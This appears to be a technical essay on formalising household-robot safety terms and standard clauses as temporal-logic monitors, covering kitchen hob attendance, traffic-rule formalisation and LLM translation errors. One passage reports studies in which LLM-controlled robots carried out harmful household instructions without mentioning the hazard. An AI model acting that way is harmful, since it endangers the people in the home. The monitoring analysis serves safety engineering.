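Measuring heat is the better way to prevent fires, and the kitchen should have a device that does this whatever the robot does. But it doesn't completely replace "unattended", because soup at 100 °C is far below the alarm temperature and can still scald a child who pulls the pan down. CENELEC acknowledges that these devices "will not detect all possible hazards due to different cooking habits".

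### Three definitions for the hob

Here are three definitions that an engineer might propose for the kitchen. In each, "unattended" means "not attended".

- **Same room:** The hob is attended if a person is in the kitchen.
- **Near and awake:** The hob is attended if a person is within 2 metres of it and awake.
- **Recent look:** The hob is attended if a person has looked at it in the last 60 seconds, or O[0,60] looked.

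The table applies the definitions to five invented cases, assuming perfect sensors. A miss is a case where the hob counts as attended under the definition but a sensible parent would disagree. A false alarm is the opposite.

| Case | Sensible answer | Same room | Near and awake | Recent look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult is asleep in a chair 1.5 metres from the hob | Unattended | Miss | Correct | Correct |
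| A five-year-old is alone, watching the pan from a stool beside it | Unattended | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Soup is simmering while a parent helps with homework 3 metres away, having last looked up three minutes ago | Attended | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| A parent beside a frying pan has had their back to it for two minutes, talking on the phone | Unattended | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| The robot is stirring soup and nobody else is in the kitchen | Disputed | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended |
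| **Total for the first four** | | **3 misses** | **2 misses, 1 false alarm** | **1 miss, 1 false alarm** |

"Same room" is close to the official guidance for frying, but it has the most misses. "Recent look" has the fewest errors, but it depends on knowing where someone is looking. It also adds a delay, because the automaton's 60 seconds start only after the definition's 60 seconds have run out. The hob can therefore go two minutes without anyone looking at it before the automaton enters Due.

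None of the three definitions handles the case of the child, because none requires competence. Adding "adult" fixes this case but excludes a capable 15-year-old and includes a grandparent with dementia. The definitions also leave out responsibility. A guest who comes in for a glass of water satisfies "same room" without knowing that there is a pan to watch.

A fourth definition counts the hob as attended if the person responsible for it is in the kitchen. That person is whoever lit it or last agreed to take over, provided that the family has put them on a list. This definition gets the child and the homework right but misses the sleeping adult and the phone call. Requiring the person to be awake would leave the phone call as the only miss, with no false alarms. The robot needs to recognise a few familiar people, which is easier than judging a stranger's age or attention.

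The list also lets the family decide the disputed case. They could list the robot as an attendant for simmering but not for frying. The manufacturer should allow this only if the hob has its own heat cut-off, because otherwise the robot would be both the attendant and the system that checks whether an attendant is present.

### How well current models judge people at home

Instead of defining these words, an engineer could ask a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, whether anyone is minding the pan. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether this works is mixed.

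Vision-language models are weak at judging where a person is looking. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two to four objects. In some, he kept his head still and moved only his eyes. The models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, were substantially worse than people at identifying the object, mainly because they relied on the direction of his head. In the kitchen, such a model could classify a parent as watching the pan when the parent is facing the hob but reading a phone on the worktop. It could also miss a quick sideways glance from someone chopping onions.

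*VL4Gaze* (2025) likewise reports that even large models struggle to interpret gaze reliably unless trained for it. *Eyes on VLM* (2026) finds that judging whether several people are looking at the same thing is considerably harder than judging the gaze between two people. A robot checking whether a parent and child were both watching the pan would face the harder task.

Models do much better when asked directly about a visible danger. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm. When asked whether the instructions were risky, ten of the twelve models correctly identified more than 87% of them. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes,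 the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

This suggests that a monitor should query a model separately at regular intervals rather than rely on the planner to detect the problem. A two-second reply is fast enough for a hob with a 60-second timer. The 87% figure needs some caution, however, because it covers only hazardous instructions, and a model that classified every instruction as risky would score 100%. Every hazard was also visible to the main camera from the start, which is seldom true in a real kitchen.

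Models miss many hazards when they have to find them on their own. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), models explored simulated homes and reported the hazards they found. The best had an F1 score of about 35%, against 98% for a human inspector, and the models' errors were mostly omissions. The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can spot a robot's unsafe actions in video. It proposes pairing a small, fast model that screens every moment with a large, slow one that reasons about the scene. This would suit the hob, where a person detector could run constantly, with the larger model running only when the scene is unclear.

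### "Vulnerable", "foreseeable" and "without consent"

Other words in hazard analyses need the same treatment, which is to propose a proxy and look for the cases it gets wrong.

People are vulnerable to particular things. A toddler is vulnerable to tea, tablets and knives, while someone who is blind may be at risk mainly from a robot parked in the hallway. The engineer should therefore replace "vulnerable" with one predicate for each hazard, such as "cannot hold a full cup". Age is a simpler proxy, for instance under 12 or over 75, but it raises a false alarm for a fit 80-year-old and misses a 40-year-old with a broken wrist who cannot take a full cup safely. SafeGate, from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, keeps a profile of the person being served that records their age group, mobility and cognitive state and lists any unknown attributes.

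Perception can fail even when the definition is good. In Chang and colleagues' scenes where there was a risk of poisoning, such as from placing medicine within a child's reach, the models caused the hazard in 61.1% of episodes. The instructions also had to state that everything in the images was real, because otherwise the models often called the baby a doll before acting.

"Foreseeable" describes what the designers could have expected and not anything in the kitchen, so no sensor can ground it while the robot is working. Tsai and colleagues note that ISO 13482 covers hazards under intended or "reasonably foreseeable" use. In practice, a hazard counts as foreseeable if the analysts listed it, and the monitor checks the items on their list. If no analyst thought of a child climbing on the robot to reach the biscuits, the monitor misses it, although any parent would have thought of it. The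 remedy is to have more people, including parents, review the list. SafeGate also has a language model look for hazards before each task, and the system asks the user to create a safety template for any hazard that doesn't match an existing one.

"Without consent" is easier to monitor, because agreeing is an event that the robot can record. SafeGate's hazard categories include effects on third parties who have not consented, such as a visitor whom the robot is about to help out of a chair at someone else's request. A first attempt at a proxy is that the person has said yes. It misses a visitor who said yes to something else, and one who agreed and then changed their mind. A better version records who agreed to what and lets them withdraw:

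consent(person, action) = ¬withdrawn(person, action) S agreed(person, action)

This formula means that the person agreed to this action at some point and has not withdrawn that agreement since. It would still count a toddler's yes or an agreement from last year as valid consent, so it needs a rule about who can consent and an expiry time for each agreement. Even with these additions, the formula can't establish that the person understood the question.

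### Choosing a response

Once the engineers know where a proxy fails, they have several ways to deal with the cases it gets wrong.

| Response | Example for the hob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious proxy | Turn the hob off unless a listed adult is within 2 metres and awake | Frequent false alarms |
| "Unknown" triggers a question | Ask who is watching the pan | Nobody may answer, or a child may |
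| Learned classifier | Have a model judge whether an adult is watching | Errors that recur in the same kitchen |
| Leave it to a person | A parent tells the robot who is in charge | People forget |

A cautious proxy is easy to implement and explain. It works well if a false alarm does little harm, as when the robot waits a few seconds before setting off. Turning off the hob while someone is cooking is more disruptive, and a family that has to relight it four times in an evening will probably disable the rule.

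Asking suits cases where the robot has time and a person has the answer. Tsai and colleagues recommend that if the evidence for lifting a restriction is missing or out of date, the restriction should stay in force while the robot checks again or asks. For the hob, the robot could ask aloud after 30 seconds in Counting, and the timer would keep running unless a listed adult answers, which would reset it. The answer should expire after a few minutes, because a parent who says "I'm watching it" can still walk away.

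A learned classifier needs to be tested the way the monitor will use it. Suppose a camera model is right 95% of the time and gives one reading per second. The hob automaton needs about 60 "unattended" readings in a row before it acts. If the errors are independent, the chance of 60 correct readings in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and the automaton would take almost seven minutes on average to reach Due in an empty kitchen. Requiring three "attended" readings in a row before the timer resets would largely solve this.

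Real errors are seldom independent, though. A model that mistakes a coat on a chair for a parent will do so in every frame, so smoothing won't help. Engineers should therefore count errors per cooking session, not per image. If a classifier has no misses in 300 separate test sessions, they can be about 95% confident that it will have a miss in fewer than 1% of similar sessions. The test sessions have to include sleeping adults, children and coats on chairs, or the figure will be of little use for the cases that matter.

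Where mistakes are serious, people are often left to judge whether something is unattended. Under the British government's guidance on *Unattended and Suspicious items*, staff ask whether anyone nearby has left the item, check any cameras, and judge from what they find. The guidance sets no distance or waiting time for deciding that a bag is unattended. This approach handles unforeseen cases far better than a formula does, but it needs someone present and alert, and the hob rule is for times when nobody is.

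The most sensible design for the kitchen probably combines a heat cut-off, which prevents most fires without any definition of "unattended", with a robot that handles the remaining hazards. The robot keeps a list of who is in charge, asks when it is unsure, and turns the hob off if nobody on the list answers in time. It should also log every time someone overrides it. If parents keep relighting the hob in the same situation, such as during homework, the analysts have found a gap in their definition and can decide that case explicitly.

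## Turning clauses of standards into constraints

Engineers have to do more of the interpretation themselves when they work from a standard than when they work from a hazard analysis. They can ask the analysts what an unclear hazard entry means, but a standard's clauses come from an international committee, and questions about them go to a national standards body, which is unlikely to rule on how a clause applies in a particular family's kitchen. Engineers also have to pick out the few clauses about how a robot behaves from the many about what its manufacturer must do.

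### Finding the current edition

ISO 13482 is the standard closest to the kitchen robot. Its first edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. ISO confirmed this edition in 2020 and now lists it as "to be revised".

In June 2026, ISO's page still listed *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the second edition of ISO 13482, as a final draft in the approval phase. ISS, the Serbian standards body, dates that stage to July 2025. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in its *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so ISO may have published the new edition since June. A team should check ISO's page before it starts and record which edition it used.

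An earlier draft with the same title, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), proposed dropping the clauses on robots that carry people, adding professional service robots, and introducing clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts.

The 2024 draft also limits its scope "primarily to human safety" and does not mention animals there, whereas the 2014 edition includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate". A rule against carrying hot tea past the family's dog could therefore lose its basis in the standard. The engineers should keep the rule because the dog could still be scalded, and justify it by the hazard analysis alone.

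### Five types of clause

In the 2024 draft, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An engineer looking for binding constraints starts with the "shall" clauses and sorts them by what they yield.

| Type of clause | Example | Does it become a formula directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric limit | ISO 10218-2:2025 limits the force and pressure on each part of the body | Yes, after conversion to something the robot can control |
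| Required function | The ISO 13482 draft covers restart interlocks | Yes |
| Reliability level | The ISO 13482 draft sets the performance required of each safety function | No |
| Duty to assess risk | ISO 12100 requires designers to identify hazards and estimate their risks | No |
| Information for the user | The ISO 13482 draft covers markings and the user manual | No |

The collision model described earlier converts the force limits into speed limits. Other numbers in a standard define its scope rather than a safe limit. ISO 13482, for example, does not apply to robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. Translating this into the safety rule G(speed ≤ 5.6), in metres per second, would be a mistake, because the rule would allow a kitchen robot to move at 5 metres per second.

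A restart interlock keeps a machine from starting again by itself after a safety stop. If a person has to reset it, the formula is:

G(safety_stop → (reset R ¬start))

This is stricter than the kitchen formula for UCA-3, which lets the arm restart by itself. The analysts might decide that pressing a button after every stop is too much to ask of a family, but they should make that decision explicitly.

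Reliability levels cannot become formulas because a formula applies to a single trace, whereas a reliability level describes how often the equipment fails. Under ISO 13849-1, a safety function with performance level d, the second highest, has less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A million hours is about 114 years, so no family's log could confirm that rate, and engineers have to establish it from the design and component data.

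The last two types can still lead to constraints indirectly. A risk assessment produces hazard entries, which engineers can translate like any others. A manual might limit the arm's load to 2 kilograms, which a monitor could then check. In both cases, the constraint comes from what the manufacturer found or decided, so another manufacturer could comply with the same clause and have a different constraint.

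For most hazards, the draft has separate subclauses on safe design, safeguarding, information for use, and verification. A runtime constraint normally belongs under safeguarding. One kitchen entry can involve several hazards. Moving a hot drink near a person could fall under extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads, and collisions, so an engineer who looks for a single matching clause will probably miss some requirements.

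### Translating "hazardous speed"

The 2024 draft lists speed control among the functions of a service robot's safety-related control system. It defines a hazardous speed as the speed of a point on the robot that creates an unacceptable risk. The requirement for an engineer to translate is therefore that the control system must keep every point on the robot below a hazardous speed.

#### Subject and condition

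The subject is a point on the robot, not the whole robot. This matters for an arm because its parts move at different speeds. If the wrist turns at 2 radians per second while the gripper holds a knife, a point 20 centimetres from the wrist's axis moves at 0.4 metres per second, even if the wrist stays in place. Read literally, the definition excludes the knife because it is not part of the robot. The engineer should include held objects and record that this goes beyond the wording. The sentence has no condition, so it applies whenever the arm can move.

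#### Cross-references

The draft defines "unacceptable risk", but deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes a risk assessment, for which the draft relies on ISO 12100. A separate annex specifies how reliable speed control must be. For the speed at which people approach, the draft refers to ISO 13855, the source of the usual 1.6 metres per second. A footnote requires anyone who uses those figures to consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

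If two standards disagree, the more specific one takes precedence. ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, which covers one kind of machine, so it overrides general standards such as ISO 12100 where they differ.

#### Undefined terms

The definition of a hazardous speed contains no number. ISO noted in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed. The limits in ISO 10218-2, the obvious substitute, do not cover children or homes. The safety analysts therefore have to choose a speed and justify it. Similarly, the draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits.

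#### Predicates

A note to the definition allows the speed to be absolute or relative. Relative speed measures harm better, because the force of a collision depends on how fast the two bodies approach each other. But if a child runs into a stationary arm at 3 metres per second, the relative speed is also 3 metres per second, so the robot violates its constraint without moving. Zanella and colleagues use the same case to show that defining safety can become a philosophical problem.

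A shield can control only the arm's own speed, so the engineer should choose absolute speed here. Two inputs are then enough:

- v is the highest speed of any monitored point on the arm or on an object it holds.
- "within_reach" is true unless a reading shows that everyone is too far away for the arm to touch them before it can slow down.

#### Formula

With the kitchen's handover limit of 0.1 metres per second, the formula is:

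G(within_reach → v ≤ 0.1)

The arm may move faster when nobody is near. The definition of "within_reach" follows the same reasoning as the separation distance for hot drinks and gives the arm time to slow down.

#### What the formula leaves out

The engineer should also record which parts of the requirement are missing from the formula, so that somebody else deals with them.

| Left out | Reason | Where it belongs |
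|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the speed control | A trace does not reveal a failure rate | Design of the hardware and software |
| Sharp objects | A knife can injure someone at 0.1 m/s | A separate rule for each kind of object |
| Children and frail people | The limit came from data on adults | Risk assessment, with medical advice |
| A child running into a stationary arm | The robot may have no action that prevents it | Padding and rounded edges |
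| Advice on where to use the robot | It is addressed to the family | User manual |

The draft supplied no values for the finished formula's one threshold and two inputs. It was mainly useful for drawing attention to individual points on the arm and to people the usual data do not cover.

### What researchers did with traffic rules

Translators of traffic law have gone further, partly because courts have already interpreted many of its vague words. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), divide the work into "codification", which expresses a rule's structure in logic, and "concretisation", which gives the rule's predicates a measurable meaning. They consider the second harder.

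Rizaldi and colleagues take one of their rules from the German law on overtaking. A driver who moves into the left lane must not endanger anyone following in it. They write this as G(begin_overtaking → safe_distance_behind). The law does not define "endanger", so they relied on court decisions and legal commentaries, which allow a driver to make the following car slow down if it can do so safely and without a collision. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their test for a safe distance is correct. The proof covers the physics of braking but cannot show that a court would always interpret "endanger" in this way.

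The next part of the law was harder to translate. After overtaking, the driver must return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues first required the car to start merging exactly when it was safe to return:

G(merging ↔ safe_to_return)

Their example car violated this rule, as almost any overtaking car would, because starting to merge takes only an instant while returning usually remains safe for longer. They weakened the rule to G(merging → safe_to_return), which the car satisfied. The weaker rule no longer requires the car to return, so a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies it. They suggest that signal temporal logic could relax the original rule with a time limit, for example G(safe_to_return → F[0,t] merging). Someone would have to choose t, which the law does not specify.

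#### Keeping a safe distance

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger et al., 2020) draws on German law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. It restates each rule in precise ordinary language before writing it as a formula, so lawyers can check the interpretation without reading logic. The same step would help the kitchen's safety analysts.

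Their rule for following another vehicle can be simplified to:

G((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts) → safe_distance)

The car must keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle started to cut in during the last three seconds. The exception is necessary because a driver who cuts in can make the distance unsafe before the car behind has time to react. Maierhofer and colleagues chose the three-second parameter themselves.

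They calculate the safe distance from both vehicles' speeds and braking abilities and the rear vehicle's reaction time t:

d = v_rear²/(2a_rear) − v_front²/(2a_front) + v_rear t

They assume that the rear car can brake at 10 metres per second squared and the front one at 10.5, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the safe distance is about 11 metres. Changing only the reaction time, to the one second that Rizaldi and colleagues used in their example, would almost triple the distance to 32 metres under the same wording of the law.

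Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from drone footage of German motorways. Of these vehicles, 62.92% kept a safe distance throughout, 77.92% kept to the speed limits in the rules, and 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. One likely reason for the low figure for distance is that drivers often close in on a slower vehicle before they change lanes. Under the rule's assumptions, which include a short reaction time, a car travelling at 126 kilometres per hour behind a lorry at 90 needs a gap of 42 metres. A more human reaction time would require longer gaps and produce even more violations.

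Three rules had a compliance rate of 100%, but the recordings hardly tested them because no vehicle stopped, reversed, or had to make room for an emergency vehicle.

The printed definition of "unnecessary braking" also contains a mistake. It has the form "if the car is braking, then the braking is abrupt", which is true of any car that is not braking. The rule against unnecessary braking would therefore forbid a car from travelling at a steady speed. Since 94.93% of the vehicles passed, the software presumably used a different definition.

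Another of their rules can be checked on recordings but not in a moving car. It forbids a car from moving into the right lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp will later join the motorway, and a moving car can only predict whether that vehicle will join.

#### Two versions of a vague rule

*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which researchers, a car manufacturer and a law firm formalised 111 German traffic rules. Because many of the rules contain vague terms, the team wrote each one in two versions. One is meant to detect with certainty that a driver has complied and the other that a driver has not, so cases in between remain undecided.

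This would suit "hazardous speed". In the kitchen, the team could treat 0.1 metres per second as certainly acceptable for contact with a forearm and anything above 0.39, the limit from the simple collision model, as certainly too fast. The shield would enforce the lower limit. An investigator reading the logs after an accident would not have to classify a speed of 0.2 as a violation of the standard, because the team never established that it was one.

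*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates a standard on critical driving scenarios into temporal logic. It defines "danger" using the safe distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published model of careful driving, which leaves fewer parameters to tune. But Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out that the RSS rules have no legal basis. They also found that only two of the earlier formalisations they reviewed took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback.

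Rizaldi and colleagues could look up court decisions about overtaking, but no comparable body of decisions exists for household robots. An engineer who wants to know whether 0.2 metres per second is hazardous in a kitchen has to rely on experiments and the analysts' judgement.

### Where monitors fit in aviation standards

In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2026) organises monitors by the levels into which aviation standards divide an aircraft. ARP 4761 covers safety assessment, ARP 4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers software. The three main levels are the item (such as a single sensor), the system, and the whole aircraft. Engineers have to trace each requirement down through the levels and back up. For autonomous aircraft, Schirmer adds a level for the mission and another for the operation, which sets limits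 on every mission.

The table gives one of Schirmer's examples for each level, with an invented counterpart for the kitchen.

| Level | Aircraft | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The laser scanner produces a valid measurement at least once a second | The depth camera produces an image at least every 0.1 seconds |
| System | The change in speed over the last second matches the measured acceleration | Two different sensors agree on the distance to the nearest person |
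| Aircraft or robot | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within a second | After a stop command, the joint sensors show that the arm is still within 0.2 seconds |
| Mission | The aircraft passes waypoint A, then B, then reaches G | The robot collects the cup before it goes to the table |
| Operation | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds | If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot clears the doorway within 10 seconds |

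The levels help engineers find gaps. For example, none of the three kitchen UCAs leads directly to a monitor that detects when two sensors disagree. The US aviation regulator and NASA have used the hierarchy in flight tests. However, Schirmer's properties are illustrations rather than translations of particular clauses, so engineers can use the mapping to see where a monitor belongs but must write its formula themselves.

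The aviation standard ASTM F3269-21 calls for a safety monitor on unmanned aircraft with functions that are hard to certify, such as neural networks. The monitor observes the function's inputs and outputs, and switches control to a simpler recovery function if the behaviour goes outside safe bounds. If a drone left its authorised area, for example, the recovery function might release a parachute. A language model that directs a robot in a household kitchen is also hard to certify, so this architecture would suit that robot too, though engineers would still have to define the safe bounds.

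### Satisfying the formula and conforming to the standard

A robot can satisfy G(within_reach → v ≤ 0.1) and still not conform to ISO 13482, because its speed sensor might be too unreliable, its manual might lack a required warning, or its manufacturer might never have assessed the risks. ISO 12100 also sets an order of preference for reducing risk, with safe design first, safeguards second and information for the user last, so a manufacturer who could have fitted a lid to the cup cannot simply rely on a monitor instead.

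A robot can also violate the formula and still conform, because the 2024 draft allows protective measures to differ from those it specifies if a risk assessment supports the alternative. For example, a robot with a soft, light arm might conform while moving at 0.3 metres per second beside a person.

A correct formula covers only the use its engineers wrote it for. Zanella and colleagues explain that under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, only an application, not the robot itself, can count as collaborative. The same arm needs a new assessment when it switches from handing over sponges to handing over knives. SafeGate's developers adapted its templates from ISO 13482, but the templates do not establish conformity with that standard.

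The difference has legal consequences because two annexes to the 2024 draft relate its clauses to the safety requirements of European machinery law. A manufacturer who advertised a robot as conforming to the standard because its monitor had detected no violations would be claiming conformity with the whole document, though the monitor had checked only one formula.

### Paywalls and copyright

Anyone can check Maierhofer and colleagues' formulas against German traffic law, because the law is public. They cite the relevant paragraph for each rule, published the full set online, and invited lawyers and developers to contribute their own. A parent or safety researcher would have to buy the standard to check a kitchen robot's formulas against it. ISO charges 204 Swiss francs for the 2014 edition, which is 79 pages long.

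Buying one standard may not be enough, because the 2024 draft lists more than 40 others as "indispensable for its application", and most of them are also for sale. A free preview of the draft includes the definition of "hazardous speed", which depends on the term "unacceptable risk", but ends before defining that term. Someone with only the preview can see that the formula needs a number but cannot check whether the manufacturer has interpreted "unacceptable risk" correctly.

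Copyright restricts what buyers of a standard can share. ISO's notice forbids reproducing any part of the document or posting it online without written permission, so a team without that permission cannot publish each clause beside its formula, which is what a reviewer would most like to see. The team can publish the clause number, the edition, a paraphrase, the formula and the reasons for each threshold. A reader without the standard could then question the choice of 0.1 metres per second, but would have to trust that the paraphrase is accurate and that the team has not overlooked a relevant clause.

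## Translation errors by people and language models, and how to catch them

Several of the published formulas discussed so far do not mean what their authors intended. For example, a robot can satisfy two of the rules for UCAs only by never sending the command. People who knew temporal logic well wrote these formulas, so such mistakes are not limited to beginners. Language models can now write formulas, and they make some of the same mistakes. A team that knows which mistakes are common can choose checks that detect them.

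### Mistakes people make with LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a speaker at a robot planning talk make a mistake while introducing LTL. Nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. The team then ran four surveys. In the first, 90 students in a university logic course wrote and answered questions, which helped the team design the other three. Those went to 57 students, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

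The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether particular traces satisfied a formula.

| Translation | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| English into formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

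The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out the "always" operator, G. Someone who means G(p → q) writes p → q, which applies only to the first step of the trace. English speakers often leave "always" unstated, so the shorter formula looks complete.

Half of the 57 students overlooked that "until" (p U q) requires q to happen eventually. The kitchen formula for UCA-2 uses "releases" instead to avoid this requirement. Other participants wrongly thought that p had to become false when q became true.

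Some of the researchers also misused "eventually". For "the red light is on in exactly one state", they wrote a formula equivalent to F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This requires the light to be on in some state and off in every later one, but the light can also be on in any number of earlier states.

Greenman and colleagues seem to be mistaken in describing the formula G(red) U ¬red as impossible to satisfy. Under their own definition of "until", a trace in which the light is off at the start satisfies it, because ¬red is already true and so G(red) never has to hold.

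The participants worked on abstract formulas without software to test their answers, so engineers with good tools might do better. But experience alone does not prevent errors. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave a similar test to 24 people, most of them specialists attending a symposium on temporal logic for AI. They got 8% of the trace questions wrong, 20% of the translations into English and 34% of the formulas they wrote.

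That test included a version of LTL for finite traces, such as recordings. On an infinite trace, G(X p) means that p holds in every step after the first. No finite trace can satisfy it, because the last step has no next step. An engineer who runs such a formula on a recording of one evening could therefore see a violation only because the recording ended.

In both studies, people wrote formulas less accurately than they read them. In the symposium test, they were best at judging traces. This suggests asking safety analysts to judge examples of the robot's behaviour, since they know the hazards but may never have seen a temporal formula.

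### Structured English

One way to avoid writing formulas by hand is to write in a restricted form of English that a program can translate. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe FRET, a requirements tool from NASA that does this. Its language, FRETish, has fixed places for the condition, the component responsible, the timing and the required response. UCA-3 might become:

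*When in_path, the arm shall within 0.2 seconds satisfy still.*

FRET turns such sentences into temporal formulas with time limits, so the writer cannot forget the "always". The fixed vocabulary also removes some ambiguities, because each keyword has one meaning. Greenman and colleagues asked participants for a formula for "blue will turn on", meaning that the blue light is on now or later. Some participants reasonably took it to mean that the light is off and then comes on. A structured language makes the writer choose between the two meanings.

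However, writers have to learn the language, its assumptions and the cases its templates do not cover. A well-formed sentence can also express the wrong requirement. The sentence above still has the loophole described earlier, because an arm can satisfy it by pausing for only an instant. FRET also can't determine whether 0.2 seconds is short enough or whether the camera can detect a person in the arm's path.

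### Language models as translators

#### The safety chip

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to use a language model for household rules, a "safety chip" built with OpenAI's GPT-4. A person writes constraints in English, the model translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the formulas. A program then combines the formulas into one automaton, which monitors a second language model as it chooses the robot's actions. If an action would violate a constraint, the system blocks it, explains why and asks for another.

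Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five constraints each. Some constraints covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while others covered what it did with objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| System | Runs without violations, room constraints | Runs without violations, object constraints | Tasks completed, object constraints |
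|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 38% | 30% | 94% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 84% | 94% | 88% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks every violation and the simulator gave it the exact value of every predicate. The last two rows are more useful to compare. Because of translation errors, up to 16% of runs still had a violation, and the robot could not complete some harmless tasks.

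Yang and colleagues rely on experts to check the formulas, citing Greenman and colleagues' finding that LTL is easier to read than to write. But the researchers tested in that study still misread 15% of formulas. Yang and colleagues' own illustration is an example of the difficulty. It translates "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" with U, an "until" that requires the fish to go in the fridge eventually, so a robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish violates the rule. The paper's appendix translates similar sentences with a weaker "until" that avoids this.

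#### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents, giving each model five attempts per requirement, for a total of 450 formulas. They judged every formula by hand and accepted any correct way of expressing the requirement. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of its attempts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 81% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 75%. Across their five attempts, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each produced at least one correct formula for 93% of the requirements, but someone still had to identify the correct ones.

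Averages conceal large differences between requirements. All six models translated one long requirement about retrying a failed connection correctly every time, because its parts corresponded closely to LTL operators. They did worst on a short one that permits a manual override except under two special conditions, with only 17% of attempts correct. In the kitchen, the equivalent would be "the robot may move a hot drink unless a person is too close". The models' typical mistake was to write something like:

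G((hot ∧ ¬near) → may_move)

This formula allows the robot to move when nobody is near but does not forbid it to move when somebody is. If a child comes close, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true even if the robot still has permission to move. The correct version is G((hot ∧ near) → ¬may_move).

The next hardest requirement was that only the person who started a call could talk, while everyone else could only listen. The models translated it correctly 27% of the time, often covering one role and leaving out the other. Safety constraints often involve exceptions and roles, such as who may take over the cooking, so models may succeed less often on them than they did overall. Fifteen requirements is also a small sample, and companies have since released stronger models.

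A formula can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system that uses grammar rules to keep its output well formed. On its test set, 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning. The 27.8% success rate is much lower than Newcomb and Ochoa's, probably because the test sets and scoring differ.

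Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in a review of 38 studies. The leading models produced well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time, but no study reported an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. The reviewers warn that checking a plan against a wrong formula gives false assurance, because the checker can report no violations in a dangerous plan. Many of the studies used older models, and the reviewers rated most of their main conclusions at the lowest level of certainty.

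#### From written policies to specifications

Translation is easier when the source already describes exact procedures. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each action of a software agent before it takes effect. One of its test policies, for an online shop, requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. Agent-C's specification language expresses this as a "before" rule, which requires the agent to have identified a customer before it looks up an order, and the order to belong to that customer.

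Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the specifications from the shop's policy document, then enforced them on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in 115 customer service tasks. The agent followed the policy in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as with hand-written specifications. Without enforcement, it followed the policy in only 23% of tasks.

Equal scores do not show that the two sets of specifications mean the same thing, because the tasks may not have included the situations where a difference would matter. The model's version also contained some unnecessary checks.

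The hand-written specifications can have gaps too. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues call their formula for this rule faithful, but for gift cards it checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless another check prevents it, a refund could go to someone else's gift card.

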